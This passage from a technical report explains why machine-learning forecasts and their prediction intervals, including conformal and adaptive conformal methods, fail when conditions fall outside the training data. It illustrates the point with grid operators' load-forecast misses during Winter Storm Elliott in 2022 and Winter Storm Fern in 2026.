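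Haque and colleagues argue that the linear models' apparent steadiness is misleading. Those models had already collapsed to a simple oscillation or a flat average on the original signals, so a change of frequency could not make their forecasts much worse. They probably collapsed because one set of weights has to serve every frequency. A pure sine wave sampled at regular intervals obeys $x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$, where $\omega$ is the angle it covers per step. With 10 values per second, the weight on $x_t$ is 1.62 at one cycle per second and 1.90 at half a cycle per second. Weights that suit one frequency are wrong for the other, and the error builds up over 100 steps. A small difference between a model's usual error and its error under a shift is therefore a good sign only if the usual error was small.

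Part of the failure at the lowest frequencies may come from too short an input rather than from extrapolation. Fifty values cover five seconds, so the model never receives a full cycle of a signal below 0.2 cycles per second. Those frequencies make up more than half of the lowest test band in the two families with varying timing. Some of those signals would be hard to predict even with a perfect method.

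### Why validation data cannot choose between the models

Developers usually choose between models by their error on held-out data. In the invented system, where the polynomials are fitted to dense, noise-free data, the root-mean-square error inside the training range is 1.91 GW for the straight line, 0.52 GW for the quadratic, 0.46 GW for the cubic and 0.27 GW for the quartic. Developers would therefore choose the quartic, but at −20 °C it is 16 GW too low, the largest error of the four.

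More data from the same range would not help. Take the family of models

$$g_c(T) = 30 + 0.6\,\max(0,\, 15 - T) + c\,\max(0,\, -10 - T).$$

The last term is zero on every day at −10 °C or above, so all these models make the same forecasts and have the same validation errors, whatever the value of $c$. At −20 °C, their forecasts differ by 10 GW for each unit of $c$. A value of 0.5 gives the true 56 GW, 0 gives 51 GW, and −0.6 gives 45 GW, as though every heater had reached full output at −10 °C. More data from days at −10 °C or above would not help the analyst choose $c$. That requires information from outside the archive, such as the number of homes with backup heaters or records from a colder region with similar housing.

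Splitting the archive by temperature rules out some bad models. Suppose the developer fits on days at 0 °C or above and tests on the colder ones. A tree whose coldest leaf runs from 0 to 2 °C forecasts 38.4 GW at −10 °C, against a true load of 45 GW, while the heating-degree line is exactly right. The test correctly ranks the line above the tree, but it can't show what happens below −10 °C, because every model in the family $g_c$ forecasts the test days exactly.

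*Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate* (Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a more realistic system. It uses a formula for how much carbon dioxide plants take up, driven by simulated weather, so the right answer can be calculated for any climate. Four researchers each built a model, one linear and three neural networks, without knowing which input was which. One input, wind speed, was irrelevant. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average, all four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the archive for testing. At sites on other continents they still scored above 0.7. In a changed climate three of the four fell below 0.6, which the paper describes as virtually no skill.

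Several factors in the formula level off in extreme weather, and the researchers' analysis indicates that the networks had not learned this from the data. A long short-term memory network, a design for sequences, performed best. This version had a built-in maximum output, so its predictions had to level off, as much of the true process did. Reimers and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a design whose behaviour outside the data matches what they expect of the system. This requires some prior knowledge of the system. In the invented power system, where demand climbs faster in severe cold, a built-in maximum would have made the forecast worse.

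## Why error scores and prediction intervals do not reveal the failure

Once a model is in service, its operator can compare every forecast with the outcome. Most organisations condense those comparisons into an average, and a failure that lasts two days barely changes an average over a year. Suppose a load forecast is off by 2% on 363 days and by 20% on the two coldest. Its mean error for the year is

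$$\frac{363 \times 2\% + 2 \times 20\%}{365} = 2.1\%.$$

A competing model that is off by 2.2% every day gets a worse error score, even though its error on the two coldest days is about a ninth of the first model's.

Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight, which reverses the ranking, with 2.5% for the first model and 2.2% for the rival. But a model that is off by 2.5% every day also scores 2.5%, so the figure alone does not show that the first model fails in the cold. Shorter reporting periods help a little. If both bad days fall in January, that month's mean error is 3.2%. But PJM's average error for January 2026 met its target despite the large misses during the cold spell.

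Each forecast has its own prediction interval, which could in principle widen on days when conditions fall outside the model's training range. But analysts judge intervals by their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and coverage is an average, as error scores are. Outcomes should fall outside a 95% interval on about 18 days a year, and coverage is still 95% if those are the 18 coldest days.

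### How models produce an interval

A *quantile model* predicts the two ends of the interval directly. For a 95% interval these are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Training uses an unequal penalty: if the model proposes $q$ for the quantile with probability $\tau$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

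For the upper end, $\tau$ is 0.975, and each gigawatt by which the outcome exceeds $q$ adds 39 times as much to the loss as a gigawatt by which it falls short. Training therefore raises $q$ until only one outcome in 40 exceeds it. The resulting interval describes how much recorded outcomes vary for similar inputs, but not how uncertain the fitted relation is. A quantile forest takes its limits from the outcomes in its trees' leaves, so for any day colder than those in the training data, it returns the limits of the outermost leaf. In the invented power system, the interval at −20 °C is about 43.8 to 45.0 GW, while the true load is 56 GW.

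A Gaussian process's 95% prediction interval is its forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Far from the training data, the standard deviation levels off at a value that depends on the developer's settings. If that value is 4.9 GW, the standard deviation of load in the training data, the process that forecasts 37.2 GW at −20 °C gives an interval of about 27.6 to 46.8 GW. The interval is 19 GW wide, yet the load at that temperature is more than 9 GW above its upper limit. The interval is reliable only if load outside the training range varies in line with the assumptions built into the settings.

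An *ensemble* combines several models, usually networks trained from different random starts, and widens the interval where they disagree. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2,$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks expect in the outcome, and the second is their disagreement. Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout use the same sum, but they obtain the different versions by randomly varying the weights of one network or by switching off some of its units. Disagreement is a fair measure of error only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose five networks forecast 50, 50.5, 51, 51.5 and 52 GW at −20 °C. Without noise, their interval is 49.6 to 52.4 GW. It misses 56 GW because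 all five lack the same information about backup heaters.

### The conformal guarantee and its condition

*Conformal prediction* can be added to any of these models. In its simplest version, called split conformal prediction, the analyst fits a model $\hat{f}$ on part of the data and computes its absolute errors on $n$ further cases, the calibration set. For a target miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width $\hat{q}$ is the $k$-th smallest of these errors, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The interval then satisfies

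$$P\big(\hat{f}(X) - \hat{q} \,\le\, Y \,\le\, \hat{f}(X) + \hat{q}\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha,$$

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, which means that swapping their order would not change their joint distribution.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) points out that, under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among all the errors. With 99 calibration days, the new error therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This holds regardless of the model's quality, since a poor model gets a wide interval.

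Even when the coverage guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all cases. Prediction intervals that cover 96% of outcomes on the warmest 99% of days and none on the coldest 1% have an overall coverage of just over 95%.

The exchangeability condition fails outside the training range, so a day at −20 °C isn't exchangeable with calibration days between −10 and 35 °C. Suppose the tree's calibration errors give a half-width of 1.5 GW. At −20 °C the tree forecasts 44.4 GW, so its interval runs from 42.9 to 45.9 GW, as narrow as on a mild day. The true load is 56 GW, which is 10.1 GW above the top of the interval. The half-width would have to be 11.6 GW to reach the true load, and the calibration errors provide no basis for estimating that figure.

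Exchangeability can also fail without any shift, because of how the analyst draws the calibration set. Lawal and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts how many flights a simulated jet engine has left before it fails. When they drew calibration rows at random, most engines contributed rows to both fitting and calibration. The calibration errors were too small, because a model predicts an engine it has been fitted on more accurately than a new one. Compared with setting aside whole engines, random drawing made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower and lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points. Hourly load records carry the same risk, because a random draw puts hours from one cold day in both sets.

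### Coverage in seven engineering datasets

Lawal and colleagues' benchmark covers all of these constructions. Five of its seven datasets test extrapolation. The models have to predict the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, the heating load of buildings with more glass, the output of a power plant in hotter weather, the resistance of yachts at higher speeds, and the wear of a ship's turbine at higher speeds. In the other two, the inputs mostly stay in range but their relation to the outcome changes, because the engines develop a new fault or an air-quality sensor enters its first winter.

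Lawal and colleagues ran every method five times on each dataset, with different random splits, and tuned it only on data from the training conditions. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for a target of 95%. In the overlapping shift, which is milder, the skewed test cases stay within the training range. The last column gives the average interval width in the hardest test as a share of the outcome's full range.

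| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Beyond the range or new regime | Width in hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
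| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Boosted quantile trees (LightGBM) | 81% | 81% | 48% | 25% |
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% | 27% |
| Boosted trees with a predicted spread (NGBoost) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 95% | 88%, answered cases only | 36% |

Conformalised quantile regression widens a quantile model's prediction interval by an amount learned on the calibration set. The weighted version can return an infinite interval, which counts as an abstention, so its 88% figure applies only to cases where the interval is finite.

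Under the overlapping shift, the averages fall only modestly, but they don't show where coverage is weakest. Lawal and colleagues divided each test set into groups, for instance by humidity or speed. For ten of the methods, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. Split conformal prediction covered 89% of outcomes overall and 79% in its worst group. In three datasets, the groups were ranges of the shifted variable itself, and the worst group was the one furthest from the training data.

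In the hardest test, the kind of shift mattered more than the method. The intervals from the 11 methods that always give one covered an average of 46% of outcomes in the five extrapolation datasets and 81% in the two datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Lawal and colleagues also ranked the methods with a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes. They found no systematic difference between the methods, and none came first on more than two datasets. With only seven datasets, this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

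The tree methods did worst. In the heating dataset, training buildings had glazing of up to 25% and test buildings had 40%. The quantile forest and conformalised quantile regression predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, while the observed average was 25.4. The tree methods' intervals contained between 2% and 4% of the observed values, and none for yacht resistance, which climbs steeply at high speed. Conformal calibration made almost no difference because it adjusted the intervals by an amount learned from data where they were already in the right place.

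Gaussian processes covered more outcomes because their intervals grew. On the ship data, one of them covered every outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of the outcome, too wide to be useful to an engineer. Its behaviour depended on the *kernel*, the function that sets how quickly the influence of a training case fades with distance. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by validation on the training conditions, the conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54% on the ship data and rose from 25% to 72% on the heating data.

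Tuning was no more dependable in general. Gains in validation were almost uncorrelated with gains in the hardest test because tuning produced both large improvements and large losses. Tuned models beat the default settings in 59% of cases on the random split, 58% under the overlapping shift and 49% in the hardest test.

The ensemble of networks gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but the intervals were too narrow and covered only 60% of outcomes. Multiplying their widths by a suitable factor might fix this. The factor would have to be estimated from outcomes in the new conditions, unless one learned in the old conditions also worked, which Lawal and colleagues did not test. Split conformal prediction cannot be repaired in this way, because its intervals have the same width for every case.

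Coverage tended to fall more where the point forecasts worsened more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 pairs of method and dataset. The typical error grew 70-fold for yacht resistance, but only 1.4-fold for the power plant, where the models were trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%. Knowing only that a model is extrapolating is therefore a poor guide to the size of its error. The power plant error may have grown so little because the plant's output responded to heat above the training range much as it did just below the top of that range.

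Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from a towing tank, and each has a single cut-off between training and test conditions, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. Work in other fields has found drops of similar size. *SteelAgent* (2026) applied conformalised quantile regression to the tensile strength of steel with a target coverage of 90%. When it held out one entire data source, coverage was about 38%, or 52.4 points below the target. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) examined electricity prices in New South Wales after October 2021, when Australia's market began to settle trades every five minutes. A 90% interval set before the change and not updated covered 51.5% of the next 400 days.

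### Reweighting past errors

Covariate shift has a principled correction. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced *weighted* conformal prediction, which applies to the calibration errors the same ratio $w(x)$, frequency in use over frequency in training, that reweights test errors. For a new case $x$, error $i$ receives the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_j w(x_j)},$$

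and the half-width is the smallest value that at least 95% of the total weight does not exceed. The new case counts in the total too, and because its error is still unknown, the method treats it as infinite.

Suppose 100 calibration days include five cold ones, and half of the coming days will be cold. Cold days become ten times as common, so each gets a weight of 10, and each mild day gets about 0.53. The calibration weights add up to 100. If tomorrow is cold, its own weight of 10 raises the total to 110, and the known errors account for only 91% of it. A 95% interval needs at least 95%, so the method can only give an infinite interval. If tomorrow is mild, the known errors account for over 99% of the total, and the interval is finite.

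The method abstains here because five cold days are too few to support a 95% interval. Analysts measure this shortage with the *effective sample size*. If $v_i$ is day $i$'s share of the calibration days' total weight, the effective sample size is $1 / \sum_i v_i^2$. In this example it is 19, although there are 100 calibration days. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues under the overlapping shift, the method abstained on 76% of yacht cases, where the effective sample size was 7, and on at most 1% of cases in the four datasets where it was above 120. Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced abstention. In the six datasets where the exact weights were known, the method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with the estimated ones.

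Weighted conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the weights use the correct ratio of new to training input densities, according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). In practice, analysts have to estimate that ratio. Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish training inputs from a batch of new ones and derived the weights from its output. On the first morning of a freeze, a grid operator has no such batch, only one or two unusual days in the weather forecast.

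Beyond the training range the correct ratio is infinite, and the calibration data can justify only abstention. In the five extrapolation datasets the method abstained on 98% of cases. It answered about 3% of the concrete cases, but its intervals covered only 67% of those. Abstention reflects a lack of evidence about the error, which may itself be small. On the power plant data the method abstained on 95% of cases, although typical errors had grown only 1.4-fold. An operator who discarded all of those forecasts would probably have thrown away many usable ones.

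Weighting cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the air-quality sensor data, at most 1.6% of winter cases were outside the earlier range on any single input, but cold weather and ageing changed how the sensor's signal related to carbon monoxide. The weighted method gave intervals for 32% of the winter cases, and 95% of those intervals contained the true value, though no theorem guaranteed this coverage. Other methods did worse. The Gaussian process's intervals contained between 69% and 74% of outcomes each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% on held-out hours from before December. Coverage fell when winter began, so validation on the earlier months did not reveal the problem.

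### Widening the interval after a miss

A failure that lasts for months leaves time to learn from it. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the interval after every outcome. It keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at the target $\alpha$, and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it covered the outcome, and $\gamma$ is a step size. The next half-width is the $1 - \alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly.

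Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 because it gave fairly stable intervals that could still follow the shifts in their data. With a target miss rate of 0.05, each miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475. In a daily forecast, ten straight days of misses lower it from 0.05 to 0.0025. If a freeze lasts two days and the interval misses on the first, the second day gets a 95.5% interval instead of a 95% one. The miss also adds one large error to the calibration record, but in a record of 365 days that moves the quantile by about one place.

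Even a very low working rate helps little if the record contains no large enough errors. Suppose the tree's largest past error is 3 GW. Until errors from the freeze enter the record, its widest finite interval at −20 °C ends at 47.4 GW, more than 8 GW below the true load. An eleventh miss pushes the working rate below zero, and the interval becomes infinite.

A larger step reacts faster but overshoots. With $\gamma = 0.05$, one miss lowers the working rate to 0.0025 and a second lowers it to −0.045. The freeze is over by then, but each hit restores only 0.0025, so the forecast's intervals are infinite for the next 18 days.

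The guarantee for the method concerns the long run. Whatever the data, Gibbs and Candès prove that after $T$ forecasts

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the settings above and a year of daily forecasts, the right-hand side is 0.52, so even a miss rate of 57% would satisfy the bound. Reducing the right-hand side to 0.01 would take 19,100 daily forecasts, or 52 years. The bound describes the worst case, and typical behaviour is much better.

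Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. Its coverage stayed about as close to the target as chance would allow, while fixed intervals failed badly on some stocks, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is good evidence that the method copes with a crisis lasting many months. However, the experiment could not have detected a two-day failure, because it measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, in which two missed days change the result by 0.4 points.

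Hourly forecasts do not speed things up if they are made a day ahead, because the method has to wait for each outcome. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a forecast made $\tau$ steps in advance, for which the update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

This amounts to $\tau$ separate sequences, each updated once every $\tau$ steps. Hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead have one sequence for each hour of the day. In a 48-hour freeze, the first 24 forecasts use working rates from before the freeze, and the other 24 each use a rate that reflects only one miss from the freeze.

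El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. In simulations where each error resembled the one before, the ratio of the two explained the quality of the intervals well. It explained less when the simulated series switched abruptly between regimes. A one-day delay is short compared with a sensor fault that lasts all winter, but it takes up half of a two-day freeze.

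### Faster recovery and announced changes

Much of the work since 2025 tries to shorten the recovery. Ordinary adaptive methods keep the errors that older versions of the model made, even after the relation has changed. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead refit the model after each outcome and recompute every error in a window of recent cases, as though each case had been absent from the fit. For certain models, including kernel ridge regression, a shortcut makes this affordable. The recomputed error is

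$$R_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{f}(x_i)|}{1 - S_{ii}},$$

where $S_{ii}$ measures how strongly case $i$ influences its own fitted value.

Jun and Ohn tested this on a simulated series of 1,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes abruptly after the 250th. With a target of 90%, their method covered 90.5% of outcomes in the linear version of the test. The same regression model without recomputed errors covered 95.5%, with intervals over 40% wider. On electricity prices, crime rates and the share price of the insurer AIG, the older methods' coverage dropped sharply when conditions changed and recovered gradually, while their method's coverage stayed nearly constant. The shortcut doesn't extend to boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, and results depend on the length of the window. The method also can't adjust to new conditions on the first day, because it needs outcomes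 from those conditions to recompute the errors.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) reports a similar limit. In its simulations, a model that was updated with each new case had the narrowest intervals and stable coverage overall, but its coverage still dipped when the data changed.

Sun and Yu (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* that such dips are unavoidable for any method that only reacts to changes, so they try to anticipate them. Their algorithm assigns each period to one of several states, such as weekday and holiday or normal and peak traffic, and keeps a separate record of errors for each. A second model predicts the next state, and the algorithm combines the error records of the likely states to form the interval. This suits conditions that recur, because the algorithm can immediately reuse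 the errors it recorded when they last occurred. It is less suited to a state that has never occurred. If the archive contains no day near −20 °C, the algorithm has no errors recorded for such days and has to use errors from milder weather or return an infinite interval.

Sometimes the date of a change is known in advance, as with new market rules. Li asks what a forecaster gains from knowing it and separates two aims that a single coverage figure combines. An auditor reviewing a finished quarter wants the share of misses to match the target, while a dispatcher needs the next interval to contain the next outcome. Intervals that are too wide for half the quarter and too narrow for the rest can still meet the auditor's target, but the dispatcher could not rely on any of them.

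Li proposes that, on the announced date, the dispatcher discard all earlier errors and start again. If the new errors are independent, the expected gap between the next interval's coverage and the target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ outcomes, and Li proves that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. In simulations with a large shift, the average gap at the 50th forecast was 3.5 points, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods that did not use the date.

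Results were less encouraging for real changes. Li examined nine announced changes in electricity markets and at a central bank. Only the Australian change was large enough to test whether restarting the adaptive method on the announced date helped. Fifty days after that change, the coverage of every method's interval over the following days was still at least 45 percentage points away from its target.

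A weather forecast also predicts a freeze some days ahead, so an operator could discard the old errors when the freeze arrives. But Li's rule needs at least two new errors before it returns a finite interval. With one forecast a day, both days of a two-day freeze would get an infinite interval.

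## Electricity demand forecasts in record cold and in lockdown

Winter Storm Elliott froze the central and eastern United States for only a few days in December 2022. PJM's two worst days were Friday 23 and Saturday 24. On the Friday, temperatures in some areas fell by 29°F within 12 hours, while the previous record drop was 22°F, in 2014. Because there was so little time to correct errors, the first day's forecast was especially important.

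### Four forecasts that were too low

Four large operators underestimated demand: PJM, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The PJM figures below come from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) and the others from S&P Global (2023). Errors are percentages of the actual peak.

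| Operator | Day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | −6.6% |
| PJM | 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% |
| SPP | 22 December | not given | 47,157 | about −9% |
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% |
| ERCOT | 23 December | about 71,000 | 73,910 | about −4% |

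Grid operators usually aim for an average forecast error of no more than 3%. But Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for the federal energy regulator, told S&P Global that the individual misses matter, rather than the average.

Published figures for PJM's peak on 23 December differ by more than 4,000 MW. A PJM spokesperson gave S&P Global a figure of roughly 140,500 MW, while PJM's final report gives 136,010 MW. Most of the difference comes from *demand response*, the reductions customers make when PJM calls on them. PJM served about 135,000 MW at the peak, but it adds the reductions back to judge the forecast fairly. It had expected reductions of 4,336 MW, and the preliminary total was about 140,000 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). Customer data later showed reductions of only about 1,100 MW, which accounts for the lower final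 figure. The same document gives 140,500 MW as the peak of the January 2014 cold spell, so the spokesperson may have confused the two events.

PJM lowered its estimate of the forecast error as it lowered its estimate of the peak load. It first reported that load had exceeded the forecast by 10%, then revised this to 8%. In the final figures, load exceeded the forecast by 9,042 MW, which is 7.1% of the forecast or 6.6% of the actual load.

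### Errors in the weather inputs

Some of the forecasts used weather predictions that were wrong. ERCOT's head of system operations said that the cold came "deeper and quicker" than the national weather models had forecast. SPP told S&P Global that its load models may have produced lower forecasts because of predicted snow and ice that never came.

The evidence is mixed on whether bad weather forecasts contributed to PJM's error. Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reported that the cold intensified far faster than anticipated. PJM's report lists the extreme weather itself and the holiday as main causes, without dividing the 9,042 MW error between them, and does not include bad weather forecasts among the main causes. One way to separate the causes is to rerun the load model with the actual temperatures, since any remaining error must come from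 something other than the weather forecast.

### ERCOT's holiday adjustment

ERCOT's forecasts also had an error unrelated to the storm. On 6 December, ERCOT upgraded its main forecasting system, supplied by Itron, and the forecasts then counted the effect of holidays twice. For example, if a holiday normally lowers peak demand by 3,000 MW, counting it twice makes the forecast 3,000 MW too low.

Accounts differ on how much the double count contributed to the miss. An ERCOT spokesperson named it as a contributing cause, but ERCOT's review found that staff had discovered it in the days before the storm. Itron's director of forecasting denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT had chosen not to use Itron's forecasts during Elliott. ERCOT relied instead on other forecasts, including a backup system from General Electric whose models could use only one weather provider. Calvin Opheim,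 an ERCOT forecaster, said this system made larger errors than the Itron models would have made. If both accounts are right, the double count worsened the forecast mainly by forcing ERCOT to use a less accurate backup.

Texas may also have had poor training data for severe cold. ERCOT cut off 20,000 MW of customer load during the February 2021 freeze, according to *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards (NERC). Unless analysts correct for this, the recorded load in those hours understates demand, as it does after PJM's calls to reduce load.

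### Load models without comparable days

PJM's error is the clearest case of extrapolation. PJM had trained its load models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and it confirmed in its report that Elliott's temperatures were outside that sample. The severe cold also coincided with a rapid temperature drop, strong winds, a holiday and the start of a weekend. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016, before the training data began.

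The peak load of 136,010 MW was below PJM's record at the time, about 143,000 MW in February 2015, and close to the peak PJM had expected for an average winter. A check that flagged only record loads would have flagged neither the forecast nor the actual load. PJM's older data included harsher winter days, but they fell outside the three-year window.

Rooftop solar panels, data centres and new appliances gradually change how much electricity people draw from the grid at a given temperature, so a model trained on old records can misestimate present demand. A short training window reduces this problem but includes fewer rare days. PJM's short window therefore gave it some protection against conditional shift while narrowing the training range. A longer window would have included the 2014 freeze, but demand during that freeze reflected the buildings and appliances of 2014.

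PJM considered whether a recent switch to electric heating in many homes had caused the Elliott error. After such a switch, a model trained on earlier winters would underestimate load even at familiar temperatures. PJM's staff checked federal heating statistics and found no sign of a switch large enough to explain the error.

Other operators described similar gaps in their data. MISO said that no December day in its records came close to the temperatures it expected on 23 December, though its records may have contained similar cold in January or February. SPP said that it had too few past cases of extreme wind chill to estimate the effect on load. Neither statement shows how much of the error came from extrapolation.

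The holiday made PJM's problem worse. PJM had tended to overestimate holiday load in earlier years, so its forecasters had introduced corrections to lower those forecasts. Before Elliott, staff raised the forecast for 23 December from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, roughly a fifth of the increase needed. Their preliminary forecast for 24 December was 124,000 MW. But early on 23 December, before the worst of the cold had arrived, load was running below the forecast. The forecasters attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to continue the next day, so they lowered the final forecast for 24 December to 121,723 MW when they should have raised it.

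### Why New England's peak forecast held

ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, forecast its peak accurately. Its spokesperson, Matt Kakley, could not name a definite reason but suggested two possible ones. Fewer homes in New England use electric heating, and temperatures there may have been closer to normal than in other regions, which would have given the software more similar past days to forecast from.

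Both explanations fit the invented power system. Where electric heating is rare, load rises less with each degree of cold, so an error in the forecast temperature causes a smaller error in the load forecast. An error in the model's assumed slope also matters less if the temperature stays close to the training range. New England's success therefore doesn't show that its software would have done better than PJM's in PJM's conditions. New England's forecasts were also less accurate away from the peak, because the Arctic air moved further east than expected.

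New England forecast its peak demand accurately but still declared an energy emergency, at the lowest of three levels, on the evening of 24 December. FERC and NERC report that the region lost more than 2,000 MW of generation to unplanned outages that day, and over 1,000 MW of imports from Quebec. Those losses, together with high demand, led to the declaration.

### Effects on plant scheduling and reserves

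PJM knew that its forecast for 23 December was uncertain and scheduled extra capacity. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) puts total scheduled capacity at more than 155,750 MW, almost 29,000 MW above the forecast peak. The forecast error used up about 9,000 MW of that margin, leaving nearly 20,000 MW to cover exports and plant failures.

Plant failures then used up the rest of the margin. Forced outages rose by as much as 22,500 MW, from about 12,000 MW at the start of 23 December to 34,500 MW around the evening peak. Either problem alone would have fitted within the margin, but together they exceeded it by nearly 3,000 MW. This rough calculation leaves out exports and plants that PJM started later. By the next morning about 47,000 MW was unavailable, most of it at natural gas plants.

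A better forecast would have solved only a small part of the problem, because the forecast did not cause the mechanical breakdowns or the gas shortages. PJM says that about 3,000 MW of plants with long start-up times were still unscheduled when it became too late to call on them. A higher forecast might have led PJM to start these plants in time, but some might have failed too.

To make up the difference at short notice, PJM drew on reserves shared with neighbouring grids, ordered generators to run above their normal maximum and cut exports. On 24 December it also called for about 7,400 MW of demand response but received about 2,400 MW.

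Demand stayed high overnight. The lowest load on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years, and PJM's forecast for it was also too low. PJM normally uses spare power at night to pump water uphill into reservoirs, which can then generate electricity in the morning. With so many plants out of service, PJM could not refill the reservoirs.

PJM avoided cutting off customers, but several operators further south cut a total of more than 5,400 MW of load, the largest controlled cut in the history of the eastern grid. According to FERC and NERC, Duke Energy Carolinas ordered cuts on the morning of 24 December as its own outages grew and PJM curtailed exports to it. At the worst point, unplanned failures during the storm had put 90,500 MW of generation across the eastern grid out of service.

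### Changes after the storm

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) records that PJM and its members adopted the 30 recommendations in PJM's report as action items and completed some before the following winter. PJM asked an independent party to look for ways to improve its forecasting. It also began reviewing when it should schedule more reserves a day ahead. Extra reserves can help even if the demand forecast for the next unusual storm is also bad.

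ERCOT said it had fixed the double count and planned to seek bids for another backup forecast from an outside supplier. ISO New England began adding cities to its weather inputs, which may reduce errors when cold air takes an unexpected path. According to Utility Dive, staff at the federal regulator noted that demand had also exceeded forecasts in some areas during cold spells before Elliott.

### The overestimate of January 2026

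During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much demand. Its forecast for Tuesday 27 January was at least 7,300 MW too high, and the error in the temperature forecast explains about 6,000 MW of that, or 82%. The 7,300 MW figure compares the forecast with the highest load of the whole cold spell, so if Tuesday's peak was well below that load, the total error was larger and the share due to temperature smaller. The estimate of temperature's effect also assumes that each degree changes load by roughly the same amount throughout this range.

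That leaves at least 1,300 MW unexplained. Closed schools and offices are a plausible cause, but part of the remainder could equally come from overestimating how much demand had grown since the previous winter, so the figure cannot be used to measure the effect of closures.

The published figures give little support to another possible explanation, that PJM had corrected its models too far upwards after underestimating load during Elliott. PJM attributed 4,000 MW to growth and colder expected weather. Adding that to its record from January 2025 gives about 147,700 MW, slightly more than the forecast of 147,347 MW. Growth and weather are therefore enough to explain the forecast without an extra safety margin, although this calculation cannot rule one out.

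PJM also had a better precedent for Fern than for Elliott, because the January 2025 record was only a year old. More training data on cold days would not have corrected the temperature forecast.

### French demand in lockdown

In the spring of 2020, lockdowns changed electricity use while the weather was ordinary. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied how well forecasting models performed after this change in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity supplier. They gave their models observed temperatures instead of forecast ones, so errors in the weather input cannot explain the results.

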